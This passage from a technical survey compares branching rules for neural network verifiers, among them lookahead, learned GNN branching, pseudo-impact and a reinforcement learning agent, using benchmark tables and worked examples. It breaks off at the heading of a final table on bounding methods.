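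| Benchmark | Problems | BaBSR | BaBSR + lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact + lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Digits 20 × 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| Digits 2 × 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| Digits 4 × 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| Digits 6 × 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

In total, lookahead raised the number of problems solved from 1,192 to 1,228 with BaBSR and from 1,174 to 1,201 with pseudo-impact. The paper's headline figure of up to 57% more solved problems comes from NAP with BaBSR, where the number rose from 30 to 47. On the larger digit networks, lookahead made little difference and sometimes reduced the number solved.

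The NAP result also depends heavily on the settings. Davis and colleagues varied the lookahead depth, which is probably the number of tree levels on which lookahead is used, since their main setting appears as 5 in the results. Marabou solved 47 problems at depth 5 and 45 at depth 10, but only 36 at each of depths 1, 4, 6 and 8. There is no obvious reason why 5 should be so much better than both 4 and 6, so a gain of about 6 problems over plain BaBSR is better supported than a gain of 17. Trying more candidates did not help either, as Marabou also solved 47 problems with 5 candidates but only 39 with 20.

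The average times cover only solved problems, so they can rise when a method solves more of the slow ones. On NN4Sys with pseudo-impact, lookahead solved 12 more problems, and the average rose from 150 to 238 seconds. That rise is possible even if the original 82 problems took as long as before, provided the extra 12 averaged about 840 seconds, which is well within the time limit. The higher average therefore does not mean that lookahead slowed the verifier down.

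With BaBSR on NN4Sys, the benefit of lookahead seems to come from the lemmas rather than from better splits. Marabou solved 80 problems with or without lookahead. The average time was 127 seconds with plain BaBSR, 115 with lookahead and lemmas, and 148 with lookahead but no lemmas. On NAP, removing the lemmas did not change the number of problems solved.

The overhead of lookahead varies by problem. On an easy NAP problem, lookahead raised the total time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, of which the trials took 2.17 seconds. On a hard NN4Sys problem, it cut the total time from 538 to 66 seconds, of which the trials took only 7 seconds.

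### Results in α,β-CROWN

The comparison in α,β-CROWN is a stricter test because the baseline, FSB, already uses trial splits. Davis and colleagues ran lookahead at depth 2 with 15 candidates for the first five rounds of branch and bound, then switched to FSB. They also tried switching after one round and after ten. The verifier can process many subproblems at once in each round.

The table covers true requirements that needed branch and bound. Of the first five networks, CNN-A-Adv classifies digits and the other four classify small colour photographs. TinyImageNet is a larger set of photographs. Times are averages in seconds over the proved requirements. The second count of proved requirements applies to all three lookahead settings.

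| Network | Proved, FSB | Proved, lookahead | FSB time | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 90 | 90 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 21.5 |
| CIFAR10-ResNet | 19 | 20 | 69.5 | 64.2 | 64.3 | 57.3 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 32 | 32 | 19.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 47 | 47 | 19.8 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| CNN-A-Adv | 107 | 107 | 14.8 | 11.9 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 116 | 117 | 26.1 | 24.7 | 22.7 | 24.9 |

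(In the paper's comparison of one, five and ten rounds, the times for CIFAR100 and CIFAR10-ResNet appear to be swapped, because the five-round times are the reverse of those in the main results. The table above corrects this.)

Lookahead proved 413 requirements and FSB proved 411, but lookahead was faster on all six networks. Davis and colleagues report average speedups between 15% and 24%, but the average times imply speedups between 7.5% and 22%. Three of the reported speedups match the times of a different network, so some speedups are probably in the wrong rows.

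The paper does not report tree sizes for these runs, so we can't tell how many subproblems the better splits avoided. Most of the time savings came from very few decisions. On five of the six networks, one round of lookahead saved more than 70% as much time as five rounds. Ten rounds were slower than five on four networks.

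## Graph neural networks trained to imitate strong branching

Lu and Kumar run trial splits in advance, rather than during the proof as filtered smart branching and lookahead do. They apply strong branching to thousands of subproblems, record how much each split raises the bound, and train a graph neural network to predict the ranking of the splits. On one network, the trials for a single training example took about 200 seconds, while the trained model chooses a ReLU in about 0.02 seconds.

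The model is a graph neural network (GNN). For each node in its input graph, it keeps a list of numbers, called an embedding, and repeatedly updates it from the embeddings of neighbouring nodes. The survey *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (2021) groups the method with learned branching rules for integer programming. Gasse and colleagues (2019) had already trained a GNN to imitate strong branching in that setting, using a graph that links variables to constraints. Lu and Kumar argue that this general graph suits verification poorly because the GNN updates all constraints at once and in the same way, ignoring the order of the layers in the network being verified.

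### The verified network is the graph

In Lu and Kumar's method, the graph is a copy of the network under verification. It has one node for each input, one for each ReLU and one for the output, and its edges carry the network's weights. Each unstable ReLU has three kinds of features:

- its pre-activation bounds l and u, its bias, and the intercept of its upper line
- its input z and relaxed output h in the solution of the linear program that bounds the current subproblem (the primal values)
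- the multipliers from the same linear program (the dual values), which measure how much the bound would change if a constraint were slightly looser

Every embedding has 64 numbers, all zero at the start. The GNN updates them one layer at a time, first from input to output and then back. On the way forward, it does the following for each ReLU:

1. A small neural network turns the ReLU's own features into a vector. Stable ReLUs get a vector of zeros.
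2. The GNN adds up the embeddings of the previous layer, each multiplied by its weight on this ReLU. Call the sum E.
3. It multiplies E by the slope of the upper line, α = u/(u − l), and separately by 1 − α, and a second small network processes the two results. With bounds of −1 and 3, these are 0.75E and 0.25E. A ReLU that is always inactive blocks E completely, and one that is always active passes it on unchanged.
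4. A third small network combines the outputs of steps 1 and 3 into the new embedding.

The backward sweep works the same way but takes E from the next layer, and it also scales the ReLU's own features by the multipliers. Lu and Kumar chose the two directions to match two effects on the bound. The size of a ReLU's triangle depends on the layers before it, and splitting the ReLU mainly changes the triangles in the layers after it. After two rounds of sweeps, a small network computes a score for each unstable ReLU from its embedding, and the verifier splits the ReLU with the highest score.

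The GNN applies the same few small networks to every ReLU in every layer, so its number of trained parameters does not depend on the size of the network being verified. A GNN trained on one network can therefore run on a larger one.

### What the model sees in the running example

The table gives the features of the two ReLUs in the running example before any split. The linear program has its minimum at (1, 1), and the multipliers shown are one valid choice.

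| Feature | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation bounds | −2 and 2 | −2 and 2 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 |
| Intercept of the upper line | 1 | 1 |
| Input z in the linear program | 2 | 0 |
| Output h in the linear program | 2 | 1 |
| Multiplier on the upper line | 1 | 0.5 |

The first three rows are identical for the two ReLUs, so they don't help choose between them. The last three rows are enough to find the right split. DRG-BaB's score is the error h − max(z, 0) times the multiplier, which is 0 for h1 and 0.5 for h2. A GNN won't necessarily learn this formula, but its inputs include all the values required to compute it.

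Lu and Kumar tested how much the features from the linear program matter by training a second GNN without them. They compared the two GNNs on 260 requirements for a network with 3,172 ReLUs that classifies small colour photographs. The table gives the average number of branches for each GNN.

| Difficulty | BaBSR | GNN without linear program values | Full GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 641 | 441 | 319 |
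| Medium | 1,504 | 721 | 529 |
| Hard | 1,931 | 968 | 773 |

The reduced model kept about 60% of the full model's improvement over BaBSR on easy requirements and about 80% on the others, so bounds, biases and weights account for most of the benefit. A verifier that never solves a linear program could still use this kind of GNN.

### Learning a ranking from strong branching

The training labels come from the measure m, the capped average gain defined in the section on strong branching. The GNN does not have to predict m itself, because the verifier only needs to know which ReLU ranks highest. Many candidates also have almost the same effect, and Lu and Kumar thought that learning an exact order among them could do harm. They therefore sort the candidates into ten classes by m and train only on pairs from different classes. If j is in a higher class than i, the loss for the pair is

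loss = max(0, 1 − (score(j) − score(i)))

and the total is the average over all such pairs. In the running example, m is 0.5 for h1 and 1 for h2, so h2 should rank higher. If the GNN gives h1 a score of 0.8 and h2 a score of 0.5, the loss is 1.3. It falls to zero once the score of h2 is higher by at least 1.

A model trained on these labels also inherits the short-sightedness of strong branching. On the earlier network, strong branching splits ten nearly useless ReLUs before h1 and h2, and a perfect imitation would do the same. Sorting into classes may hide the small difference in m, but the model still cannot learn from these labels that h1 and h2 are the better choice.

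### Collecting the training examples

Lu and Kumar picked 565 random photographs and a random wrong label for each. They used a binary search to find a perturbation size that BaBSR could only just solve within 800 seconds. At each subproblem, they tested roughly 140 ReLUs, made up of those BaBSR ranked highest and a random selection that covered at least 5% of every layer.

The training data also has to include subproblems from late in a search. For a quarter of the requirements that BaBSR had settled in time, the whole search used strong branching. For the rest, the verifier made between zero and ten splits with a fast rule, recorded one strong branching decision, and repeated this until it had about 20 examples or the search ended. The fast splits let the verifier reach later stages without running hundreds of seconds of trials at every step.

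The training set had 17,958 examples and the validation set had 5,923. At 200 seconds each, generating them would take about 1,300 hours on a single processor core. *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification* (Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar, 2021) reports less than 24 hours on ten CPUs, which is consistent with that estimate only if each CPU ran about six trials at once. Training the GNN took about 6 more hours.

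On the validation examples, 83.1% of the GNN's choices were correct. Lu and Kumar count a choice as correct if its value of m is above 0.9. This threshold is presumably relative to the best candidate, because if most splits brought both children within 10% of closing, searches would end after a few splits instead of hundreds.

### When the model chooses badly

After one bad split, the GNN tends to make another. Suppose it splits h1 first in the running example. The active child still has a lower bound of −0.3, reached at (1, 1), and the features of h2 are unchanged. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, a wasted split can leave nearly all the features unchanged, so the GNN will probably make the same mistake on both children. Lu and Kumar expect this especially after splits in late layers, when the verifier uses loose pre-activation bounds.

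Their remedy is a fail-safe that checks m after each split, using the children's bounds, which the verifier needs anyway. If m is below 0.2, BaBSR proposes another ReLU, and the verifier solves two more linear programs to measure that split, then keeps the better split. The check catches only splits that achieve very little. In the running example, h1 would pass with an m of 0.5, and BaBSR would have proposed h1 in any case.

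The search used BaBSR's choice for an average of 6.6% of decisions on the network used for training, and for averages of 5.0% and 3.6% on two larger networks. The share was 65% for one requirement, so the GNN can fail badly on individual problems.

The verifier can also learn from these failures during the proof, which Lu and Kumar call online learning. If BaBSR's choice beats the GNN's and the GNN has made the same mistake at least twice, the verifier adjusts the GNN's parameters by one small gradient step on the loss

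loss = score(GNN's choice) − score(BaBSR's choice) + γ·[m(BaBSR) − m(GNN) > t]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1 and t = 0.1. The first two terms lower the score of the rejected ReLU relative to the one that worked better. The last term is meant to strengthen the correction when BaBSR's choice was clearly better, but as printed it has no effect on the gradient, because both values of m are measurements that do not depend on the GNN's parameters.

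### Results on the training network

The main test used 1,666 requirements for Base, the 3,172-ReLU network, with a limit of one hour each. A requirement is easy if BaBSR took less than 800 seconds, medium if it took 800 to 2,400 seconds, and hard if it took longer. All three methods in the table computed bounds the same way and differed only in the branching rule. The table gives the average time over all requirements and the average number of branches over those that every method solved.

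| Requirements | Rule | Mean time | Mean branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (467) | BaBSR | 545 s | 579 | 0% |
| Easy (467) | GNN | 273 s | 286 | 0.2% |
| Easy (467) | GNN, online learning | 209 s | 253 | 0.2% |
| Medium (773) | BaBSR | 1,370 s | 1,405 | 0% |
| Medium (773) | GNN | 592 s | 583 | 0.4% |
| Medium (773) | GNN, online learning | 556 s | 502 | 0.1% |
| Hard (426) | BaBSR | 3,128 s | 2,494 | 41.3% |
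| Hard (426) | GNN | 1,577 s | 995 | 21.6% |
| Hard (426) | GNN, online learning | 1,369 s | 814 | 18.3% |

The GNN more than halved the number of branches at every level of difficulty, although its training data came mostly from requirements that BaBSR could settle within 800 seconds. Branches fell most on the hard requirements, by 60%, or 67% with online learning. Geometric means show the same pattern, so a few extreme cases do not explain it. Online learning helped less consistently, reducing the number of branches for 61.5% of the requirements compared with the plain GNN.

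MIPplanet, which leaves the branching to Gurobi, timed out on 16.5% of the easy properties, 43.0% of the medium ones and 46.2% of the hard ones.

The choice of requirements makes the size of these improvements uncertain. Lu and Kumar set every perturbation size by running BaBSR. This guarantees that BaBSR never times out on easy or medium requirements, but it also fills the hard group with cases where BaBSR did unusually badly. Another rule that was equally good overall would have different bad cases, so it would look better than BaBSR on this group. The gains on easy requirements are harder to explain this way. The binary search also discarded perturbation sizes at which BaBSR found a counterexample, so the results provide little evidence of how quickly the GNN finds one.

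The linear programs were also so slow that the time spent choosing a ReLU mattered little. On Base, the GNN took 0.02 seconds to choose one, while the linear programs for the two children took about 2.2 seconds. Even a model ten times slower would have added about 9% to the time for a split.

### Transfer to larger networks and other data

Lu and Kumar then ran the GNN trained on Base, without retraining it, on two larger networks for the same photographs. Wide has 6,244 ReLUs and the same number of layers as Base, while Deep has 6,756 ReLUs and two more convolutional layers than Base. The time limit was two hours.

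| Network | Rule | Mean time | Mean branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide (300 requirements) | BaBSR | 4,137 s | 843 |
| Wide (300 requirements) | GNN | 2,368 s | 387 |
| Wide (300 requirements) | GNN, online learning | 2,179 s | 354 |
| Deep (250 requirements) | BaBSR | 4,016 s | 417 |
| Deep (250 requirements) | GNN | 2,309 s | 209 |
| Deep (250 requirements) | GNN, online learning | 2,220 s | 199 |

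The reduction in branches was about as large as on Base. This is useful because strong branching trials take much longer on larger networks, so training on a small network avoids most of the computation. A single linear program took about 1.1 seconds on Base but 9.6 seconds on Deep.

The timeout figures are less clear. The plain GNN timed out on 12.7% of the requirements for Wide and 4.8% for Deep. Lu and Kumar report no timeouts for BaBSR, which would mean that it solved 38 requirements for Wide on which the GNN timed out. But Jaeckle and colleagues report the same average times and branches with BaBSR timeouts of 20.1% on Wide and 9.2% on Deep. The later figures are more plausible, because in a random sample of 27 requirements per network from the original paper, BaBSR timed out on 11% for both networks.

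The GNN trained on photographs did not transfer to a digit classifier, where BaBSR beat it on all 20 random requirements. Lu and Kumar had to train a new GNN on digits, and its advantage was smaller. Without online learning, it reduced the number of branches by 42% on a digit network with 1,226 ReLUs, and by 19% and 32% on two larger ones. On the smallest network, MIPplanet was fastest, averaging 411 seconds compared with 623 for the GNN.

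Lu and Kumar state that the data, features and bounding method should be the same in training and in use. Changing the bounding method changes both the multipliers the GNN takes as input and the gains it learned to predict. Every network in these tests also had the same kind of robust training, so the results do not show whether the GNN would transfer to a network trained normally.

### A second GNN for the bounds

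Jaeckle and colleagues kept the branching GNN and trained a second GNN to compute lower bounds on a GPU. The bounding method has a multiplier for each ReLU, and the multipliers' values strongly affect how tight the bound is. A standard solver improves them by repeatedly stepping in the direction that raises the bound. The second GNN learns to propose better directions and takes 100 steps where the standard solver takes 500. A poor proposal can loosen the bound but can't invalidate it, because any multiplier values give a valid lower bound. If the result barely improves on the parent subproblem's bound, the standard solver takes over.

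Because the bounding method had changed, Jaeckle and colleagues trained a new branching GNN on examples that used the new bounds. They also ran the bounding GNN with BaBSR's rule, which isolates the effect of learned branching.

In 2021, De Palma and colleagues ran a similar comparison in their own GPU verifier, with 100 requirements for each network. They too retrained the GNN for their bounding method, but they left out online learning because its benefit had been small. The table shows both tests, each with a one-hour limit.

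| Test | Network | Subproblems, BaBSR | Subproblems, GNN | Time, BaBSR | Time, GNN | Timeouts, BaBSR | Timeouts, GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeckle and colleagues | Base | 6,427 | 3,732 | 220 s | 131 s | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Jaeckle and colleagues | Wide | 5,274 | 2,986 | 514 s | 269 s | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| Jaeckle and colleagues | Deep | 2,784 | 1,355 | 215 s | 76 s | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| De Palma and colleagues | Base | 146,700 | 92,904 | 823 s | 634 s | 20% | 14% |
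| De Palma and colleagues | Wide | 67,496 | 25,337 | 524 s | 275 s | 11% | 6% |
| De Palma and colleagues | Deep | 15,443 | 3,959 | 234 s | 88 s | 4% | 1% |

The GNN needed fewer subproblems and less time than BaBSR's rule in all six comparisons. Its advantage therefore does not depend on slow linear programs and holds in much larger trees than those in the original experiments.

The time taken to choose a split matters more when bounds are fast to compute. In De Palma and colleagues' test on Base, the verifier with the GNN averaged about 7 milliseconds per subproblem, or 14 per split. Choosing splits for one subproblem at a time, at 20 milliseconds each, would take longer than everything else. They avoided this by scoring whole batches of subproblems on the GPU, and found that branching then took negligible time.

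The results of Jaeckle and colleagues are less consistent on some subsets. On easy Base requirements, the bounding GNN averaged 47 seconds with BaBSR's rule. With learned branching, the average is 37 seconds in the main results but 51 in the appendix, so it is unclear whether the learned rule saved time. On 100 Base requirements from a verification competition, learned branching reduced timeouts from 17% to 8%, but the average number of subproblems rose slightly, from 9,875 to 10,073.

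Jaeckle and colleagues also tested four fixed perturbation sizes, on 100 requirements, to check whether the results depended on sizes chosen with BaBSR. At every size, the two GNNs together proved more requirements than the standard solver with BaBSR's rule. This answers part of the objection about how the requirements were chosen, but the test changed both the bounds and the branching rule, so it does not show how much the branching GNN contributed.

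M. Pawan Kumar co-authored all three papers, and the GPU comparisons in the table use requirements from the original set, so they are not fully independent confirmation. In De Palma and colleagues' test, filtered smart branching, which needs no training, also produced smaller trees on average than the GNN on all three networks.

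## Scores learned from earlier splits: pseudo-impact and reinforcement learning

A verifier bounds both children of every split it makes, so over a long search it measures the real effect of thousands of splits. Most of the rules described so far discard these measurements and predict the effect of each new split from scratch. A verifier can instead record the effects of earlier splits and use them to score later ones.

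### Pseudocosts in integer programming

Integer programming solvers have learned scores from earlier splits since 1971, when Bénichou and colleagues introduced pseudocosts. A pseudocost is the average rise in the bound per unit of change in a variable, and each variable has one for rounding down and one for rounding up. Suppose a solver has rounded a variable down twice, from 0.4 to 0, which raised the bound by 2, and from 0.5 to 0, which raised it by 1.5. The rises per unit are 5 and 3, so the pseudocost is 4. If the variable is now 0.25, the predicted rise from rounding it down again is 4 × 0.25 = 1.

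The prediction takes one multiplication, while strong branching requires solving a linear program. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026) describes pseudocosts as typically much faster to compute but less accurate.

A variable has no pseudocost until the solver has branched on it. *Solving Linear Programs with Complementarity Constraints using Branch-and-Cut* (2018) describes substituting the average pseudocost of the other variables, or 1 if there are none yet. Its own solver instead collects the first measurements by strong branching, down to a depth of 6. Achterberg, Koch and Martin introduced reliability branching in *Branching rules revisited*. This method uses strong branching on each variable until the solver has branched on that variable often enough, then relies on its pseudocost.

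### Polarity: how evenly the bounds straddle zero

The main use of past effects in neural network verification is in Marabou, which needs another rule for the first few splits. One such rule is polarity, from Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*. For a ReLU with pre-activation bounds l and u:

polarity = (u + l)/(u − l)

Polarity is 0 for bounds of −2 and 2, 0.5 for −1 and 3, and almost 1 for −0.01 and 10. A value near 1 or −1 means one phase covers nearly the whole interval, so one child will probably be about as hard as the original problem. The rule therefore picks the ReLU with polarity closest to 0. It considers only the first 5% of unstable ReLUs, counting from the input, because splits in early layers can tighten the bounds of more later ReLUs.

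Polarity takes almost no computation, but it does not measure the ReLU's effect on the output. In the running example, both ReLUs have a polarity of 0, so they are tied under this rule.

Wu and colleagues compared ReLU splitting with splitting the input box. On 300 digit-classifier problems, Marabou solved 203 by splitting ReLUs and 97 by splitting inputs. They did not compare polarity with any other way of choosing the ReLU. They also used polarity to decide which child to search first, starting with the phase that covers more of the interval. With this addition, Marabou solved 209 of the digit problems.

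### The sum of infeasibilities

Pseudo-impact replaces polarity once a local search for counterexamples has produced some data. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) added this local search to Marabou in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*.

Marabou first asks whether the relaxation allows any violation of the requirement. If not, it closes the subproblem. Otherwise it has a solution in which some relaxed outputs may be wrong. The error of a ReLU with input z and relaxed output h is

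E = min(h − z, h)

The first term is the error if the ReLU is active, and the second is the error if it is inactive. Inside the triangle, E equals h − max(z, 0), which is the gap DRG-BaB measures, but without the weight v. The sum of infeasibilities is the total error over all ReLUs. If the sum is zero, every ReLU is correct and the solution is a real counterexample.

A linear program cannot minimise this sum directly because each E contains a minimum. The local search therefore assumes a phase for each ReLU and uses only the matching term, h − z or h. This makes the sum linear, so one linear program can find its smallest value, called the cost of that choice of phases. The table gives the costs for the running example, where a violation means f ≤ 0.

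| Phase assumed for h1 | Phase assumed for h2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 0.4 |
| Active | Inactive | 0.4 |
| Inactive | Active | 1.8 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 2.4 |

No combination of phases has a cost of zero, because the requirement holds. N ReLUs have 2^N combinations, so the search tests only a few. It picks a ReLU at random, flips its assumed phase and solves the new linear program. It always keeps a flip that does not raise the cost. If the cost rises by d, it keeps the flip with probability e^(−10d), which lets it escape from a local minimum. After two rejected flips the search stops, and Marabou splits a ReLU.

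### How pseudo-impact turns flips into a score

Every flip shows how much one ReLU affects the sum of infeasibilities. Pseudo-impact keeps a running average of these effects for each ReLU, starting at 0. If a flip changes the cost by Δ in either direction, the update is

new score = 0.5 × old score + 0.5 × Δ

The update happens whether or not the search keeps the flip. Recent flips count more, since each new one halves the weight of everything before it. When the local search gives up, Marabou splits the ReLU with the highest score. Despite the analogy with pseudocosts, the score therefore measures flips in the local search and not completed splits. (Swisa and Katz describe it as an average over splits, which does not match the original algorithm.)

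The score adds almost no computation to a decision if the verifier runs the local search anyway, but the search requires solving a linear program for every flip.

Here is one possible search on the running example, starting with both ReLUs assumed active.

| Flip | Cost before | Cost after | Δ | Kept? | Score of h1 | Score of h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to inactive | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | No | 0.7 | 0 |
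| h2 to inactive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | Yes | 0.7 | 0 |
| h1 to inactive | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | No | 1.35 | 0 |

Pseudo-impact would split h1, which leads to the longer proof, with 5 subproblems. Flipping h1 has a large effect because a violation is far less plausible with h1 inactive, so the inactive child will be easy to close, but the active child is as hard as before. The maximum rule for strong branching has the same flaw.

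Marabou would not use the score this early. Wu and colleagues consider it inaccurate at the start of a search, so they use a fixed rule such as polarity or BaBSR near the root, for example at depths below 3. They therefore choose these early splits, which matter most, without pseudo-impact.

### What the original ablation found

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 11 networks, with 90 problems each and a one-hour limit. They compared three configurations: local search with pseudo-impact, local search with the 2020 branching rule, and the 2020 rule without local search. The table groups the networks by task. The taxiing networks estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image.

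| Task | Problems | 2020 rule, no local search | 2020 rule | Pseudo-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 270 | 92 | 136 | 136 |
| Taxiing | 270 | 127 | 237 | 248 |
| Colour photographs | 270 | 65 | 161 | 166 |
| Traffic signs | 180 | 180 | 179 | 180 |

The local search accounts for most of the improvement, with about 250 more problems solved. Pseudo-impact adds only 17, and 9 of those come from a single taxiing network. (The difference would be 19 using the paper's own totals, which for the 2020 rule are slightly lower than the sums of its rows.) Pseudo-impact solved more problems than the 2020 rule on eight networks and the same number on two. On the remaining network, a digit classifier with four hidden layers, it solved 31 compared with the 2020 rule's 36.

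The two rules also solved different sets of problems. Running both versions in parallel solved 742 problems, compared with 730 for pseudo-impact alone. The paper does not report tree sizes for this comparison, so it does not show whether pseudo-impact's choices led to smaller trees.

Later tests in Marabou were also inconclusive. When Davis and colleagues ran both rules without lookahead, pseudo-impact beat BaBSR on three benchmarks and lost on the other three.

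### Learning to split by reinforcement learning

Pseudo-impact starts again from zero for every new requirement. But engineers often verify many requirements on the same network, and Swisa and Katz train a model to carry experience from one to the next. (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, instead carry over combinations of phases already proven impossible, and keep the existing branching rule.)

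Their method is reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. It has three main elements:

- The state describes the current subproblem. For each ReLU, it contains the pre-activation bounds, the phase if known, the error E, the polarity and the BaBSR score. It also contains the number of unstable ReLUs, the depth in the tree and the number of splits so far.
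- An action is a choice of an unstable ReLU and the phase to assign to it.
- The reward is a penalty that grows with the size of the subtree below the split.

The agent is a neural network. For every action in a given state, it estimates Q, the expected total future reward from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. The search takes the action with the highest Q. During training, the agent sometimes takes a random action instead, so it also learns about splits it would not have chosen.

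After each action, training moves Q towards the reward plus the value of the best next action. The highest estimate for the next action tends to be too high, so the first network selects the action and a second copy of the network estimates its value. Suppose Q is −4, the split brings a penalty of 1, and the next state offers two actions. The first network's estimates are −3 and −4, so it selects the first action, but the second network's estimate for that action is −5. The target is then −1 − 5 = −6, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves Q from −4 to −4.2. Using the first network's estimate of −3 would have given a target of −4 and left Q unchanged.

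Learning this way from scratch would take a great many searches, so Swisa and Katz also give the agent demonstrations, which are records of successful searches. An extra loss term trains the agent to rank the demonstrated action above the others by a margin, much as the graph neural network in the previous section learned to rank ReLUs from strong branching. Training takes 45,000 steps, or about two hours, per agent.

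Unlike that network, the agent can learn about effects that appear only after several splits. In the example with ten extra ReLUs, where strong branching chooses badly, splitting h1 first can lead to a tree of 7 subproblems, while splitting an extra ReLU first leads to at least 15. A penalty on tree size therefore favours splitting h1 first, even though that split has zero immediate gain.

### Results on aircraft controllers

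Swisa and Katz tested the agent in Marabou on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. Marabou checked standard safety requirements in the first set of problems, and in the second it checked whether the advice stays the same under small changes to the input. In both sets, the agent took over only after pseudo-impact had made the first three splits. The averages count each timeout as one hour.

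| Problems | Rule | Solved | Timeouts | Mean time | Mean iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (170) | Agent | 147 | 23 | 693 s | 838,987 |
| Safety (170) | Polarity | 143 | 27 | 771 s | 795,487 |
| Safety (170) | BaBSR | 145 | 25 | 776 s | 779,218 |
| Safety (170) | Pseudo-impact | 107 | 63 | 1,347 s | 1,183,587 |
| Robustness (2,970) | Agent | 2,848 | 122 | 328 s | 235,691 |
| Robustness (2,970) | Polarity | 2,826 | 144 | 349 s | 222,904 |
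| Robustness (2,970) | BaBSR | 2,794 | 176 | 377 s | 265,503 |
| Robustness (2,970) | Pseudo-impact | 2,407 | 563 | 750 s | 732,681 |

The agent solved the most problems and had the lowest mean time in both sets. The paper reports time reductions between 5.88% and 56.20%, but the largest is relative to pseudo-impact, the weakest baseline here. The agent was 10% faster than polarity on safety and 6% faster on robustness.

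The abstract also claims a substantial reduction in iterations, which the results support only in part. The agent needed about 5% more iterations than polarity on safety and 6% more on robustness, so its lead over polarity came from faster iterations. Compared with BaBSR, it needed 8% more iterations on safety but 11% fewer on robustness. An iteration is a solver step, not a subproblem, so the results do not show whether the agent's trees were smaller.

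Pseudo-impact's poor results are surprising, since it slightly outperformed the 2020 rule in the original ablation. The networks in that ablation were larger, with at least 512 ReLUs, and most took images as input, so pseudo-impact's ranking may depend heavily on the type of problem. The agent uses the weakest rule in the comparison for its first three splits, so replacing that rule may be an easy improvement.

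Compared with polarity, the agent saves about 79 seconds per safety problem and 21 seconds per robustness problem. At those rates, one agent has to be used on roughly 90 safety problems or 350 robustness problems to make up for its two hours of training.

The experiments use only ACAS Xu networks, which all have the same architecture, so they do not test transfer to a different kind of network. Swisa and Katz leave other architectures and input sizes to future work. Such transfer would be harder than for the graph neural network, because the agent's state has a separate set of entries for each ReLU, so its length depends on the size of the network.

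### When experience from one branch misleads in another

All of these methods assume that experience from one part of the search applies elsewhere. A small network shows how this can fail. Keep h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), add s = ReLU(x2) and k = ReLU(x2 + 1), and let

f = 2.2 − h1 − h2 − 2s + k

The input to k is never negative, so k needs no split. The true minimum of f is 0.2. BaBSR gives s, h1 and h2 the same score, so suppose the verifier splits s first. Both children have a lower bound of −0.8 if the verifier keeps the original pre-activation bounds. The table shows what the next split achieves in each child.

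| Child of s | Next split | Bound, inactive | Bound, active |
|---|---|---|---|
| s inactive | h1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| s inactive | h2 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| s active | h1 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| s active | h2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the verifier starts with the inactive child and splits h1, it closes that branch and records a gain of 1 on both sides. A rule that ranks ReLUs by average past gain will then split h1 in the active child too, so the proof takes 9 subproblems instead of the 7 it would take if the rule chose h2 there.

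This happens because the split on s changes where the bound is lowest. With s inactive, the lowest point is (1, −1), where the relaxation overstates h1 by 1 and is exact for h2. With s active, the lowest point is (1, 1), and the error is in h2 instead.

Pseudocosts partly avoid this problem because the solver multiplies the past average by the variable's current distance from a whole number. The closest equivalent for a ReLU is its relaxation error at the lowest point. Multiplying by that error would reduce the predicted gain of h1 to zero in the active child.

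Pseudo-impact has no such factor and relies on new flips to replace old scores. But the local search picks ReLUs at random and stops after two rejections, so in a large network a ReLU can keep an outdated score for many subproblems. The agent has more current information, since its state includes each ReLU's current error and it recomputes Q at every subproblem. The published averages don't show whether it has learned to use that information.

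## Tree size against cost per decision

A slow branching rule can produce a smaller tree than a fast one and still take longer to finish the proof. For a tree with N subproblems, the total time is roughly

total time = N × (tb + td)

where tb is the time needed to bound a subproblem and td is the decision cost. Suppose rule 1 has a decision cost of t1 and needs N1 subproblems, while a slower rule 2 has a decision cost of t2 and needs N2. Rule 2 finishes sooner only if

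N2/N1 < (tb + t1)/(tb + t2)

### How much smaller the tree must be

Suppose each subproblem requires a linear program that takes 1 second, and a decision takes 0.01 seconds under rule 1 and 0.1 seconds under rule 2. Rule 2 takes less total time if the ratio of its tree size to rule 1's is below 1.01/1.1, or about 0.92, so its tree must be more than about 8% smaller. Now suppose a GPU bounds each subproblem in 5 milliseconds, and a decision takes 1 millisecond under rule 1 and 5 milliseconds under rule 2. The ratio must then be below 6/10, so rule 2's tree must be more than 40% smaller.

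The formula counts one decision for every subproblem, but a verifier makes no decision for the subproblems it closes, which are about half of a finished tree. Halving the number of decisions lowers the two thresholds to about 4% and 27%.

De Palma and colleagues measured how much bounding times vary by running BaBSR's branching rule with several bounding methods on Base, the 3,172-ReLU network used to train the graph neural network (GNN). The last column is the mean time divided by the mean number of subproblems, so it includes the time spent on branching decisions.

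| Bounding method | Mean subproblems | Mean time | Timeouts | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
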